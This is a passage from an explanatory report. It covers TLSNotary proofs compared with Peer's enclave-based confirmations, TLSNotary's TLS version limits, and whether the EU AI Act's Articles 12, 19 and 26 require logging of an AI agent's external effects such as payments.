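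Peer, a service that exchanges ordinary money for cryptocurrency, no longer uses this kind of proof for payments. It now uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read, on Amazon's servers. Checks that took about 30 seconds now take less than one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) concedes that forging a confirmation is harder with the enclave than it was when Peer alone held the signing key. But the user's login token now enters the enclave, so the token's privacy depends on Amazon's hardware and signatures. TLSNotary's developers acknowledge that they have an interest in this comparison and point out that Peer's 30 seconds came from older software.

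TLSNotary's developers were still working toward general availability when they released Beta 1, according to the project's blog. The software supports only TLS 1.2, which most websites still accept, so it cannot produce a proof from a site that requires TLS 1.3. PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. Supporting connections designed to resist quantum computers is harder, and IPTF, an Ethereum project, describes that problem as unsolved for protocols of this kind.

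### Does the EU AI Act require a record of external effects?

The EU AI Act's logging articles do not mention external effects such as payments or emails, or require confirmations from other services or protection against tampering. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after sale and monitoring its use, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It lists specific contents only for certain biometric identification systems, such as the time of each use and the data that produced a match. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, as the privacy association IAPP notes. A log of external effects could be necessary if a system's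 risks cannot be identified without one, but that is an interpretation of Article 12's general wording, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. The duties apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.
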